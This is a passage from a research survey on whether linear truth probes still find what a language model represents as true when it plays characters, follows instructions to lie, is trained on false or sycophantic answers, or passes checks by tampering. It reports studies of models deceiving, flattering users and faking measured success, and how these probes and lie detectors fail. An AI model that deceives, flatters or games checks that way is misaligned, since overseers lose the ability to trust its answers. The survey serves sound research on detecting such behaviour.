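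The three shifts measure different things, so they don't belong on one scale. The figure for character training comes from layer 30, where probes trained on plain text did no better than chance once the statements were in chat format. At layer 56, where the AUROC was 0.92, the same measure gave +0.201 for character training and −0.029 for persona fine-tuning, using probes refitted to each trained model. The sign of the effect is better established than its size, which depends heavily on the probe. For character training, the shift was +0.04 with the original probe and scale, and +0.39 with the original direction and a new scale.

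Emergent misalignment had a larger effect than ordinary character fine-tuning, even when both used 7,049 training examples. In the misaligned models, truth scores for claims about atrocities rose by 0.44, and the models defended 45.8% of those claims. In the models trained to play a character, truth scores for the character's beliefs rose by 0.17, and the models defended 3.3% of them. But the misaligned models also defended many false claims about everyday facts, whose truth scores had barely moved. Their defence of a claim may therefore reflect a general tendency to defend claims more than a change in how they represent that claim.

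Truth scores and the model's behavior under challenge agree somewhat better for persona fine-tuning. Within a character, the model was more likely to defend claims with higher truth scores when challenged. It defended about 7% of claims one standard deviation below the average score and 27% of those one standard deviation above it. The correlation was only 0.21, so a claim's truth score only weakly predicts whether the model will defend it.

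### A separate direction for endorsement

The result closest to the question of truth and approval is in an appendix to the role-play study. Sturgeon and colleagues trained a second probe to separate falsehoods a character would endorse from falsehoods the character would reject, and it was 95.2% accurate. Its direction was nearly perpendicular to the truth probe's (cosine −0.003).

The truth probe's own scores also show that it does not mainly track the character's opinion on these statements. It gave an average of +0.41 to true statements the character would accept, −1.10 to falsehoods the character would endorse and −0.97 to falsehoods the character would reject, so endorsed falsehoods scored slightly lower than rejected ones.

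The angle itself is weaker evidence, because activations in a model of this size have thousands of dimensions, and two random directions in such a space are nearly always close to perpendicular. The researchers put the typical cosine for random directions at about 0.023. The stronger evidence is that both distinctions could be read from the activations and that the truth scores didn't follow endorsement.

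It is less certain that the second probe detects endorsement. One set of falsehoods consists of theories people once took seriously, while the other includes invented events and old errors. A probe could separate them by detecting obsolete science, without representing what Darwin in particular would say. The researchers call this the "era-topic" direction in a later appendix. A more direct test would keep each claim the same and change the character. If the aether claim scored as endorsed for a Victorian physicist and as rejected for a modern one, the probe would be tracking the character's point of view rather than a type of sentence.

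### How endorsement leaks into the truth score

A right angle between two directions doesn't stop a character from changing both scores at once. To measure this, the researchers calculated a protection gap:

protection gap = (change in score for endorsed falsehoods) − (change in score for rejected falsehoods).

At layer 30, the system prompt lowered the truth score of every kind of statement, including obvious truths. It lowered the score of endorsed falsehoods less than that of rejected ones (0.91 versus 1.88), so the gap was −0.91 − (−1.88) = +0.97.

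At layer 56, the gap was +0.86 for the system prompt, +0.93 for persona fine-tuning, +0.46 for 32 biographical hints and +0.56 for character training. It was positive for all 15 characters under the first three methods and for 14 under character training. These are raw probe scores, so they aren't comparable with the shifts in the earlier table. On a calibrated scale, the gap after persona fine-tuning was only +0.08 at layer 30. Endorsement affects the truth score consistently, but the effect is far too small for the model to represent the character's false beliefs as true.

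Some of the leak has little to do with the particular character. On Llama, biographical hints produced a gap of +0.88 at layer 30, but hints drawn at random from the other characters' lives produced +0.67, and neutral encyclopedia facts produced about +0.35. Any historical material seems to make old theories look somewhat less false on that model. The effect was more specific to the character on the smaller Qwen 3 8B, where matching hints produced a gap of +1.18 and the controls produced none.

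The researchers also checked whether the leak in character-trained models came from an overlap between the truth and endorsement directions. They removed the endorsement direction from the activations and measured the gap again. 61% of the gap remained in Llama and 78% in Qwen, so most of the shift was along the part of the truth direction that doesn't overlap with the endorsement direction.

### When the prompt tells a model to deceive

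Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) appeared to reach the opposite conclusion in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B to label statements "True" or "False" under a prompt to be honest, a neutral prompt, and a prompt to be deceptive and assess the statement incorrectly. Probes predicted the *instructed* answer about equally well under all three prompts. At layer 16 of Llama, for instance, one type of probe averaged 82.6% under the honest prompt and 79.2% under the deceptive one.

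This is partly because Long and colleagues trained a separate probe for each prompt, and under the deceptive prompt the instructed answer is always the opposite of the true one. Reversing the output of a probe that predicts the instructed answer with 79% accuracy therefore predicts the truth with 79% accuracy. The experiment can't distinguish a model that has stopped representing truth from one that still represents it while preparing to write the opposite. Long and colleagues conclude that the factual signal survives and that later layers change the output, but they didn't test this by intervening on the model.

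They also broke activations into sparse features and found large changes between the honest and deceptive prompts, mostly in the early-to-middle layers. In Llama, the sharpest changes came at about layers 10 to 16 of 32. But these figures average over true and false statements, so they show only that the model registers the instruction to deceive, not that it encodes any particular fact differently.

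To detect a real reversal, researchers need to fit one probe and apply it unchanged to every prompt. Jayabahu compared this method with refitting the probe for each of 14 variants of a prompt in the secret-bit game. The refitted probes were trained only on trials where the truthful answer was also the instructed one, and their AUROCs for truth on the deceptive trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. The single frozen probe scored between 0.875 and 1.000. On one variant, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986 on the same model and trials. Much of the apparent reversal came from refitting, at least in a game where the prompt states the secret.

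A fixed probe can also reverse, so refitting can't explain everything. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on general facts and applied it to Gemma 3 27B after telling the model that it was "opposite day". Within a few turns, the probe scored false answers as more factual than true ones. They suspected that the probe had learned which answer was appropriate, so they added opposite-day examples to its training data.

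The improved probe still reversed in some conversations. In one, the model's side of the dialogue described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually claimed to be a god. Scores for general science questions stayed roughly stable, but those for questions about the conversation's topic flipped. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the scores swung back and forth as the model took each side. Reading an explicitly fictional story had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues interpret this as role-play rather than a change in what the model knows. Some of their questions, such as whether the model has conscious experiences, lack the settled answers that a truth probe needs.

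The studies differ in where they read the activations and what they trained the probes to predict:

| Study | Where the probe reads | What the probe learned from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sturgeon and colleagues | End of a statement in the user's turn | Plain true and false statements | Endorsed falsehoods mostly stay near the false end |
| Long and colleagues | Just before the model answers | Instructed answers, separately for each prompt | The probe predicts the instructed answer |
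| Jayabahu, frozen probe | Just before the model answers | Truthful answers under one prompt | The probe still ranks by truth |
| Lampinen and colleagues | The model's "Yes" or "No" | General facts, with and without opposite day | Scores flip on the conversation's topic |

Just before a model answers, its activations must contain information about what it will write. They don't need to at the end of a user's statement, because the model is only reading someone else's claim. A probe can therefore confuse truth with output more easily just before an answer. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because the role-play researchers got much the same results when they moved the statements into the model's own turn.

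von Klinski and colleagues avoided another shortcut by testing answers that the models had written themselves. They placed both the truthful answer and the character's false answer after the same character prompt, so that a probe couldn't succeed by recognising the prompt. Many of the eight earlier probes they tested then failed to pick out the falsehoods. In a separate test, the prompt gave a character a private false belief, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, without telling the model to voice it. This checked whether a probe treats agreement with the character as truth. Every earlier probe failed this test or one of two others, which set truth against instruction-following and against the likelier answer. A new linear probe passed all three, after training on elementary facts together with examples in which the right answer broke an instruction. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) likewise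 reports that probes trained on one kind of truth did poorly when the prompt made lies the expected response, while a probe trained on every kind did well. So a probe's failure under role-play may reflect its training examples, not a loss of information in the model.

### Why a character is only a stand-in for a rater

A model can learn Darwin's opinions from its training text, and it uses them when the prompt asks it to play Darwin. It learns raters' opinions only through the scores they gave its answers, and later prompts don't have to mention the raters. A model could represent Darwin's views in detail without representing the people who rated its answers in a comparable way.

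Another difference is that a character endorses a claim about the world, while a rater endorses an answer and may do so because it is polite, confident or well organised. None of these experiments includes the troubling case for feedback training, in which a rater approves of a false answer after mistaking it for a true one.

Instructed lying is also a poor substitute for any false answers a model has learned from ratings, since those would come without an instruction. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports that probes trained on spontaneous deception worked almost perfectly on instructed deception, but probes trained on instructed deception did worse on spontaneous deception.

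Open Character Training is the closest of the five methods to feedback training because one of its stages rewards the model for preferring some answers to others. It also moved endorsed falsehoods further towards truth than persona fine-tuning did, which suggests that training on preferences might make what a model represents as true harder to distinguish from what it has learned to endorse. But the method included other stages, and its preferred answers were those that stayed in character, not those that had fooled a rater.

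## Models trained to give answers known to be false

A model playing Darwin learned Darwin's errors from its training text, so researchers can't be sure which errors it will make or whether it has also learned the correct answer to a particular question. To score a probe, they need questions that the model can answer correctly but will answer falsely. The most direct way to get such questions is to choose a rule that produces wrong answers and teach it to a model that can also answer correctly. Researchers then check whether a truth probe still works when the model follows the rule.

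### Alice, Bob and the quirky models

Mallen and colleagues built 96 models of this kind, which they call "quirky". They fine-tuned eight pretrained models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on each of 12 datasets of two-choice questions. The models learn to answer correctly when a prompt names Alice and, when it names Bob, to follow a rule that is often wrong.

| Question | Bob's rule |
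|---|---|
| Is this sum correct? | Accept only the true sum with its first digit raised by one |
| Is this city in the Northern Hemisphere? | Say yes if its longitude is east of Greenwich |
| Is this city the capital of its region? | Say yes if it is the region's largest city |
| Is this review positive? | Say yes if it contains any of 2,000 positive words |

For 37 + 45, Alice accepts 82 and Bob accepts 92. Bob also puts Sydney in the Northern Hemisphere and New York in the Southern. His errors follow a pattern that a model can learn, and a rater's stable misconceptions might too.

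The main experiment fits a probe on prompts with Alice's name and applies it unchanged to prompts with Bob's. On Alice's prompts, the correct answer is also the one the model is about to give, while on Bob's the two can differ. On questions where the characters disagree, the probe's AUROC would be 1 if it tracked truth perfectly and 0 if it tracked the model's output perfectly.

Probes at the middle layers mostly still ranked statements by truth, while some at later layers followed the output. Someone using the method in practice would have to choose a layer without Bob's answers. Mallen and colleagues chose the earliest layer whose probe had at least 95% of the best probe's advantage over guessing on familiar prompts. If the best probe scored 0.94, for example, they would take the first layer whose probe scored at least 0.918 (0.5 + 0.95 × 0.44). They proposed this rule partly because they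 had already seen middle layers do better.

They also ran the experiment in reverse. Probes fitted to Bob's answers on Bob's prompts did not simply switch to predicting the model's output on Alice's prompts. The models therefore seem to carry information about Bob's verdict even when answering as Alice. This is the experiment's closest evidence for separate representations of truth and of somebody else's judgement. But Bob's rules use simple features, such as a city's longitude or the presence of a positive word, and a model might encode these whether or not it connects them with Bob.

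### What recovering 89% of the gap means

The best method recovered 89% of the gap between truthful and untruthful contexts. Mallen and colleagues calculate this as

share recovered = (probe's AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The ceiling, which averaged 0.89, is the score of a last-layer probe fitted to correct answers on Alice's prompts. The floor, which averaged 0.53, is the score, measured against the truth, of a last-layer probe fitted to Bob's answers on his own prompts. The floor is well above 0 because Bob's rule often gives the right answer.

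The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, therefore had an AUROC of about

0.53 + 0.89 × (0.89 − 0.53) = 0.85.

The ceiling AUROC and the share of the gap recovered are both 0.89 by coincidence. Even the ceiling probe made errors, so recovering the whole gap would have raised the AUROC only to 0.89. Difference-in-means on single prompts recovered 76% of the gap, for an AUROC of about 0.80, and CCS recovered 66%, for about 0.77.

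Before the experiments, Mallen and colleagues considered that a model might represent a character's knowledge only when that character was in the prompt. If so, a probe could not have recovered Alice's answers from Bob's prompts. The results count against this possibility, at least for models trained this way.

### Harder questions

People can label easy questions confidently, but they would most want a probe for the hard ones. In a stricter test, Mallen and colleagues fitted probes only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. They measured difficulty by the size of the numbers in arithmetic questions and by population in questions about cities, counting smaller cities as harder.

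On average, the best method recovered 75% of the gap and had an AUROC of 0.79, but results varied widely between datasets. The last column below shows the result of applying the formula to the published figures.

| Dataset | Floor | Ceiling | Share recovered (%) | Resulting AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review sentiment | 0.69 | 0.99 | 92 | 0.97 |
| Hemisphere | 0.53 | 0.87 | 92 | 0.84 |
| Squaring | 0.26 | 0.82 | 75 | 0.68 |
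| Subtraction | 0.37 | 0.90 | 49 | 0.63 |
| Modular addition | 0.48 | 0.60 | 73 | 0.57 |
| Capitals | 0.89 | 0.93 | −103 | 0.85 |

The share recovered can be misleading when the floor and ceiling are close. The probe ranked statements well on capitals, but the share recovered was −103%. The share was 73% on modular addition, where numbers wrap around after 112, even though the probe did little better than guessing.

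Much of the remaining shortfall came from difficulty finding the right direction. When Mallen and colleagues fitted a last-layer probe to the correct answers on Bob's prompts, it scored 0.862 on his hard questions, while the equivalent probe scored 0.867 on Alice's. Training the models to give Bob's answers had hardly reduced the linearly readable information about truth, but a researcher without the correct answers to Bob's prompts would have recovered less of it.

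CCS can learn from hard questions that nobody has labelled, but including them made it perform worse. It recovered 54% of the gap when fitted on Alice's easy questions and only 15% when fitted on all the questions. However, it rarely switched to tracking the model's output in the later layers, which was an advantage over probes fitted with labels.

The results also depended on the details of training. The main experiments trained only a small number of added weights. Updating all the weights lowered the best method's share from 76% to 69%, averaged over every model except the largest. On Mistral 7B, varying the wording of the prompts lowered that method's share from 87% to 83% and CCS's share from 67% to about zero.

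Mallen and colleagues also tried to flag untrustworthy answers without working out the correct ones. They recorded the usual pattern of probe scores on Alice's easy questions and measured how far a new question departed from it. This distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) suspected that such detectors were detecting the names. They therefore replaced Alice and Bob with 16 names each and tested on names the detector hadn't seen. This made detection on Mistral 7B harder on many datasets, often much harder. On Llama 3.1 8B, average scores outside arithmetic were all below 0.8, and no detector worked on every model and task.

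The name can't explain the truth probes' success in the same way, because every statement those probes had to classify as true or false came with Bob's name. A different flaw could affect them. In the versions that Johnston and colleagues used, over 99% of the easy science statements were true and over 99% of the hard ones were false, so a probe fitted on the easy ones would have almost no false statements to learn from.

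### How Bob differs from a rater

Bob's rule stands in for a rater's mistakes, but nobody rated answers in these experiments. The models learned from examples labelled with the answer they should give. Their training also included correct answers under Alice's name, which made it useful for the models to keep representing the truth. Feedback training might do this too, since raters are usually right, but no name marks the answers they get wrong.

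Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that their models switch between a truthful and an untruthful way of answering. A model might instead be a human simulator, which always uses a process that doesn't track truth and gives wrong answers only where people can't check. The prompts for easy and hard questions would then look alike, with no "Bob" to mark the change. The experiments don't test whether a probe would still find the truth in such a model.

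Some of Bob's answers aren't really false, either. In the hemisphere prompt, the question is whether Bob *thinks* a city is in the Northern Hemisphere. If Bob always goes by longitude, "yes" is the right answer for Sydney. The activations still encode one answer about the city while the output gives another, so this counts as a representational gap. But the output may correctly describe Bob's opinion, as Mistral's output did for Alice's dislike of companies.

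Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) point out in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that a model that learns to answer wrongly after a trigger may represent the answer as false, or it may have learned that the trigger changes which answer is right. They compare some trained deception to a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play in the garden. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned that whining gets the door opened. Watching how it behaves when the owner is obviously sceptical would help distinguish the two.

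In the middle layers of the quirky models, a probe trained on Alice's prompts mostly did not switch to ranking statements by Bob's rule when the prompt named Bob. It should have switched if Bob's name had changed which answer the model represented as true. This is some evidence that the models still represented the correct answer, but it doesn't show that they intended to mislead anyone.

Jayabahu's secret-bit game is closer to feedback training because the model learned from rewards. The model earned +1 for a truthful answer to an ally and −1 for a false one, but +1.5 for a false answer to a rival and −2 for a truthful one. Probes fitted on ally trials ranked rival trials by truth in earlier layers and reversed the ranking only in later layers, a pattern similar to that in the quirky models. However, Jayabahu rewarded falsehoods deliberately, whereas raters reward them by mistake.

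In a harder version, the prompt did not state the secret bit, so the model had to work it out by comparing the lengths of two queues. Three attempts at reward training failed to produce a model that answered allies truthfully and rivals falsely. In a model that instead followed instructions to deceive, a probe could not read the bit up to layer 16 but read it perfectly in later layers, so it could recover an answer that the model had to calculate. However, that result provides little evidence about the effects of rewards, and in one run the model lied on only about half of the rival trials.

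### Passing the checks without being right

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) comes closer to the conflict between a good answer and one that merely looks good. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues gave models texts together with several checks on whether some outcome had occurred. In some cases, every check passed although the outcome hadn't occurred.

One dataset represents the diamond-in-the-vault scenario as short Python programs. A program might remove the diamond, add a rock of the same hardness, and change the vault's printed description so that it still mentions a diamond. Another dataset asks whether a function is correct. A function meant to add *x* and *y* might instead return 2 × *x*. It would pass the tests 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4, so a rater who looked only at those tests would approve of it, but it would fail on 1 + 2.

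Researchers have a trusted set of simple cases where the checks always match the outcome, and an untrusted set where they sometimes don't. They train a model to predict the checks on both sets, then try to turn it into a classifier for the real outcome without using correct labels from the untrusted set. This tests whether learning to predict the checks has led the model to represent the outcome the checks are supposed to measure. The quirky models, in contrast, were trained directly on correct answers.

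In the untrusted training set of the diamond data, 10% of programs pass every check without keeping the diamond safe. A classifier that reports only whether all the checks passed would therefore be right about 90% of the time. To avoid rewarding this, Roger and colleagues score each method only on cases where every check passed, and measure how well it ranks real successes above faked ones. The checks-only classifier then has an AUROC of 0.5.

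One of their methods tries to remove the appearance of success from the activations. It takes the average activation for cases that pass every check, subtracts the average for the rest, and removes the resulting direction. It then fits a probe on the trusted cases, in the hope that whatever still predicts the label is the outcome itself. Another method learns signs of tampering from cases where some checks pass and others fail.

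On the diamond data, four methods beat the simple baselines. On a dataset of stories in which an AI may fool an auditor about its profits, a classifier trained with correct labels was nearly perfect, and no other method came close. Some probes fitted on the trusted stories scored well below 0.5, so they tended to rank faked successes above real ones. On the programming data, no method closed much of the gap, and even training with correct labels gave weak results.

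A trusted set on which approval and truth always agree was therefore not enough to find a reliable truth direction. The programming data are the most relevant to feedback training, but they are poor evidence about hidden knowledge because the models could barely tell which functions were correct. The benchmarks also contain almost no correct answers that fail the checks, so they test whether a method can find truth among answers that look good, but not whether a model represents whether an answer looks good separately from whether it is correct.

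### Checking what the model believes first

Researchers need evidence that a model disbelieves the falsehood it was trained to state before they use that model to judge a probe. Cooney examined seven families of publicly available models that other researchers had trained to conceal something, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. A detector that failed on such a model might have failed because the model wasn't lying.

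Cooney therefore trained 13 models, based on two 27-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen, to state a belief in their written reasoning and deny it in their answers. One type writes in its reasoning that the user is a woman, but denies in its answers having information about the user's gender. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it uses the feminine form of the verb. On new questions where gender was relevant, the models acted on the trained belief 60% of the time with the older version of Qwen and 78% with the newer one. Using the information in a task is better evidence of a belief than the denial alone.

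The size of the activation probes' decline on these models shows in their median balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on lies and honest answers:

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer itself | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Another model reading the written reasoning | – | 0.82 |

The second probe still scored 0.85 when a prompt rather than training produced the same denials about gender, which suggests that fine-tuning caused the drop in its score. Both probes had an AUROC of 0.75 on trained lies, so they retained more information than their balanced accuracy suggests. The model that read the reasoning had an unfair advantage, because Cooney kept only cases in which the reasoning revealed the belief.

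These results seem much worse than those for the quirky models, but the probes had a harder task. Mallen's probes were trained on the same kind of question they were tested on, with a different name in the prompt. Cooney's were trained on lies about general facts and tested on lies about a model's own hidden behaviour. Cooney's probes were also meant to detect lying rather than whether a statement was true. The results show that success on one kind of planted gap doesn't carry over easily to another.

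Researchers deliberately trained all of these models to give false answers. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) proposes instead using censored Chinese models, which nobody built to test lie detectors. Choosing a probe for the censored models still involved trying ten instructions at every layer, so researchers need questions with known answers to decide which probe to trust.

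### Training on persuasive falsehoods

In July 2026, two researchers identified cases where a model's answer seemed to conflict with information it had learned. They trained the model on those answers and then looked for dishonesty elsewhere.

The researchers used blog posts whose authors' genders were on record. Language models can often infer an author's gender from the writing, even when they decline to state it. The researchers gave 400 posts to Qwen 2.5 32B and, for each one, made it argue for one gender and commit to it. It chose wrongly for 116 posts (29%), sometimes after giving reasons that favoured the right answer.

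The researchers then trained some copies of the model on its correct answers and others on its wrong ones. For a closer comparison, they also took the 284 correct answers and changed only the final word, leaving the reasoning as it was. If learning falsehoods makes a model generally dishonest, the copies trained on wrong answers should have become less honest on other subjects.

On 90 questions about topics that the Chinese government censors, training on true answers had nearly the same effect as training on false ones. Four of the trained versions adopted the government's framing about 14 percentage points less often than the original model, whether their training answers were true or false. The researchers found the same pattern with Google's Gemma 3 27B, and when they trained on rewards or preferences between paired answers instead of examples.

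The model might not have known that its wrong answers were wrong, in which case it would have been learning to make mistakes rather than to lie. To address this, the researchers sampled 16 answers to each post and had another model rate how persuasive they were, ignoring whether they were correct. They kept 34 answers that were persuasive but false. A linear probe on the activations from before the model began its reasoning correctly identified the post author's gender for 74% of these.

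That is about 25 of the 34, and with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 57% to 85%. A probe that tracked the final answer would have got all of them wrong, so the result suggests a gap between what the model represented and what it answered. But the researchers picked these answers from 16 attempts per post. The model might have answered correctly in most of the other attempts, in which case the gap might reflect an unlucky sample more than knowledge that the model regularly withholds. The researchers also trained the probe on the authors' recorded genders, so its accuracy shows that the information was available, not that the model had reached a conclusion.

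Training on the persuasive falsehoods had a slightly larger effect. Of the training sets compared, this one produced the most dishonest answers about censored topics and was the only one that increased use of the government's framing. It did not increase lying on a separate test that pressures models to lie, and the researchers did not repeat all their other tests. Telling the model during training that its task was to deceive had no consistent effect either.

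A model can therefore encode one answer and give another without becoming dishonest in general, even when training reinforces the false answer. Emergent misalignment suggests that this gap might sometimes lead to broader dishonesty. The researchers suggest that broad dishonesty may require a stable role or repeated success at concealment, but they didn't test this.

They also guessed that feedback training selects for persuasive wrong answers like these. But in their own experiment, a reward model's scores on this task also depended on whether the answer was correct, so they had to use a separate judge. Ordinary feedback training might therefore have discouraged some of the falsehoods they selected.

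## Truth directions before and after post-training

A model trained to give false answers shows what such training can do, but not what ordinary post-training usually does. Many developers release a model both before and after post-training, so researchers can look for a truth direction in each version and compare them. If post-training has taught the model to give approved answers over true ones, its activations may no longer represent what is true, or may represent it along a different direction. It is also possible that the activations are mostly unchanged and only the output is different.

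### Frozen and refit probes

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, distinguish two ways of probing a model that has changed. A frozen probe keeps the weights it learned on the earlier version, which tests whether the information is still where it was. A refit probe learns new weights on each version, which tests whether any direction carries the information now. The two probes gave different results when Ravulapalli and Chadha followed OLMo models through post-training, on a task about which items in a prompt belong together.

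Suppose that before training, true statements lie at (1, 0) and false ones at (−1, 0). The probe reads the first number and calls anything above 0 true. With equal numbers of true and false statements, these are the results after various changes:

| What training does | True statements | False statements | Frozen probe, AUROC | Frozen probe, accuracy at the old cutoff | Refit probe, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
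| Nothing | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| Shifts everything | (3, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 50% | 1 |
| Rotates by a right angle | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | 0.5 | 50% | 1 |
| Reverses | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 | 0% | 1 |
| Erases the difference | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0.5 | 50% | 0.5 |

A frozen probe can't distinguish a truth direction that has rotated by a right angle from one that has been erased. A refit probe works equally well whether the direction rotated or stayed the same, so it can't detect a rotation. Researchers also need to report accuracy and AUROC separately, because a uniform shift in a probe's scores lowers accuracy at a fixed cutoff without changing AUROC. For example, *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports that after an update to the underlying model, refitting typically changed a probe's AUROC by no more than 0.01, but the old cutoff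 no longer gave the intended rate of false alarms.

Rotation happens in practice too. Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, compared the small model Qwen3-0.6B with a version trained by GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Nabi fitted probes to separate 200 mathematics problems from 200 factual questions. Refit probes reached an AUROC of 1.00 both before and after training, but the cosine between the old and new directions averaged only about 0.45, and fell to 0.17 in the middle layers. (A cosine of 1 means two directions are the same, and 0 means they are at right angles.)

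Nabi's direction separates kinds of question rather than true statements from false ones, and a classifier that used only the words in the prompt reached an AUROC of 0.99. The study therefore shows that reinforcement learning can rotate a direction without destroying the information, but not that it rotates truth directions. Other training can change behaviour a lot while barely rotating the related direction. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) examines a direction for whether a model relies on the text it has been given. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers raised this behaviour from 57.7% to 96.1%, but the direction's cosine similarity with the original stayed at about 0.97.

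Neither frozen nor refit probes are always better. In the secret-bit game, Jayabahu found that refitting could create an apparent reversal that a frozen probe didn't show. But frozen probes failed when the task changed. Probes fitted on prompts that stated the bit scored as low as 0.282 when the model had to work it out, while refit probes reached 1.000.

### Plain facts before and after

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 8B with Meta's finished Instruct model and with an intermediate version that had learned only from example answers. Each prompt gave two true and two false statements with their verdicts, then a new statement for the model to judge "TRUE" or "FALSE". The researchers found the difference-in-means direction at the prompt's last token using five sets of statements and tested it on a sixth.

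| Statements tested on the Instruct model | Probe fitted on the Instruct model (%) | Frozen probe from the pretrained model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cities and their countries | 94.7 | 95.9 |
| Spanish translations | 95.2 | 98.9 |
| Inventors | 88.7 | 92.2 |
| Classes of animal | 98.8 | 96.5 |
| Chemical symbols | 96.2 | 95.1 |
| General facts | 82.5 | 80.9 |

On average, the frozen probe was 0.6 points more accurate than the one fitted on the Instruct model. Results were similar for the intermediate version and for Mistral 7B.

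The old direction also worked for steering. Du and colleagues measured how much of the possible change in the verdict an intervention achieved. For false statements, they used

effect = (*D*′ − *D*) / (1 − *D*),

where *D* is the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE" before steering, and *D*′ is the same difference afterwards. If steering moves the difference from −0.8 to 0.7, the effect is 1.5/1.8, or about 0.83. On the Instruct model, the pretrained model's direction had effects between 0.66 and 0.90, and these never differed by more than 0.04 from the effects of the Instruct model's own direction.

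A comparison with refusal makes this more convincing. The researchers used much the same method to find a direction for refusing harmful requests. Removing the Instruct model's own refusal direction cut its refusals from 98% to 1%, but removing the one found in the pretrained model cut them only to 95%. Post-training had changed the refusal direction a great deal, and the method detected the change.

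These statements are as uncontroversial as Marks and Tegmark's, so a direction that tracks rater endorsement, or what the model is about to output, could have passed every test. Du and colleagues therefore have good evidence that post-training preserves whatever direction guides a model's verdicts on simple facts, but they did not test cases where the truth differs from what raters would approve.

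### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, included falsehoods that a model might produce to suit its user. They started with five kinds of ordinary truth:

| Kind | True example | False example |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides | A triangle has four sides |
| Empirical | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes | Humans have 24 pairs |
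| Logical | 99 < 100 | 99 < 90 |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly | Peter Pan cannot fly |
| Ethical | A correct verdict on whether an action is wrong | The opposite verdict |

They then built a set of sycophantic lies from multiple-choice science and mathematics questions. They asked the model each question on its own and recorded its answer, say A. They asked again with a biography of an expert, such as a Stanford physics professor, who believed the answer was D. If the model switched to D, they counted that answer as a sycophantic lie. In the matching honest example, the same expert believed the answer was A and the model answered A.

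This is a careful design because the model agrees with the user in both examples, so a probe that detected only user agreement would score 0.5. The examples differ in whether the final answer matches the one the model gave when nobody had offered an opinion.

Another set tested whether probes track literal truth or what the user expects. The prompt was "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world", and the model's reply was a true or false statement. Ying and colleagues counted the *true* statements as lies because those statements went against the request. With these labels, a perfect probe for literal truth would have an AUROC of 0, and a perfect probe for meeting expectations would have an AUROC of 1.

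On Llama 3.3 70B, probes scored above 0.95 on new examples of the kind they were trained on. Probes trained on any of the five ordinary kinds also worked well on the other four, but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies and the inverted set. A probe trained on the inverted set scored about 0.28 on the ordinary kinds, which makes sense because it was partly trained to score false statements above true ones.

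A single probe trained on all the sets together did about as well on each as the best specialised probe. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists and that narrower training fails to find it. But to do well on the inverted set, this probe must score false statements higher when the model is prompted to be dishonest, so its direction can't simply track factual truth. It may be closer to whether the model is saying what the situation calls for, which a rater might also endorse.

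The sycophantic set has a different weakness because an expert's opinion is evidence. A model that was 55% sure of A might reasonably come to believe D after reading a physics professor's opinion, and a truth probe would then be right to score D as true. The researchers kept only questions on which the model had been more than 50% confident, and got similar results when they instead kept those it had first answered correctly. Neither filter shows that the model still favoured its first answer after reading the biography. The 70B model switched answers on only 8.5% of questions, and did so more often when it was less confident, as one would expect if some switches were real changes of belief.

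### Many directions, and how to compare them

Ying and colleagues argue that truth directions range from very general to very specific. To find the general ones, they trained a probe on all the kinds of truth and lie, removed its direction from the activations, and trained another, repeating this several times. The first direction was 85% to 100% accurate, depending on the kind of truth or lie. After removing the shared directions, they still found others that worked on one kind but did little better than guessing on the rest.

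They also erased the information that identified a single kind of truth. Probes for the other kinds still worked on their own kind, but transferred to only some of the others. Most of the structure seemed to be in directions shared by three to six of the sets.

The usual cosine can be a poor guide to whether two probes behave alike. It gives every dimension equal weight, although activations hardly vary along most of them. Ying and colleagues used a version that takes this variation into account:

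cosine(*w*, *v*) = *w*ᵀΣ*v* / √(*w*ᵀΣ*w* × *v*ᵀΣ*v*),

where *w* and *v* are the two probes' weights and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the test activations vary together. Suppose the activations have a variance of 100 along one dimension and 1 along another, and the probes' weights are (1, 3) and (1, −3). The usual cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so the probes look almost opposed. The adjusted cosine is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9), or about 0.83, so they in fact rank most statements similarly. Across pairs of datasets, the adjusted cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the usual one. That is a reason for caution about Nabi's angles, and about the right angle between truth and endorsement in the role-play experiments.

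### What post-training moved

Ying and colleagues ran the same tests on pretrained models. For this comparison, they trained probes on the ordinary kinds of truth except ethics, then tested them on sycophantic lies:

| Model | Pretrained version, AUROC | Chat version, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 0.74 | 0.62 |
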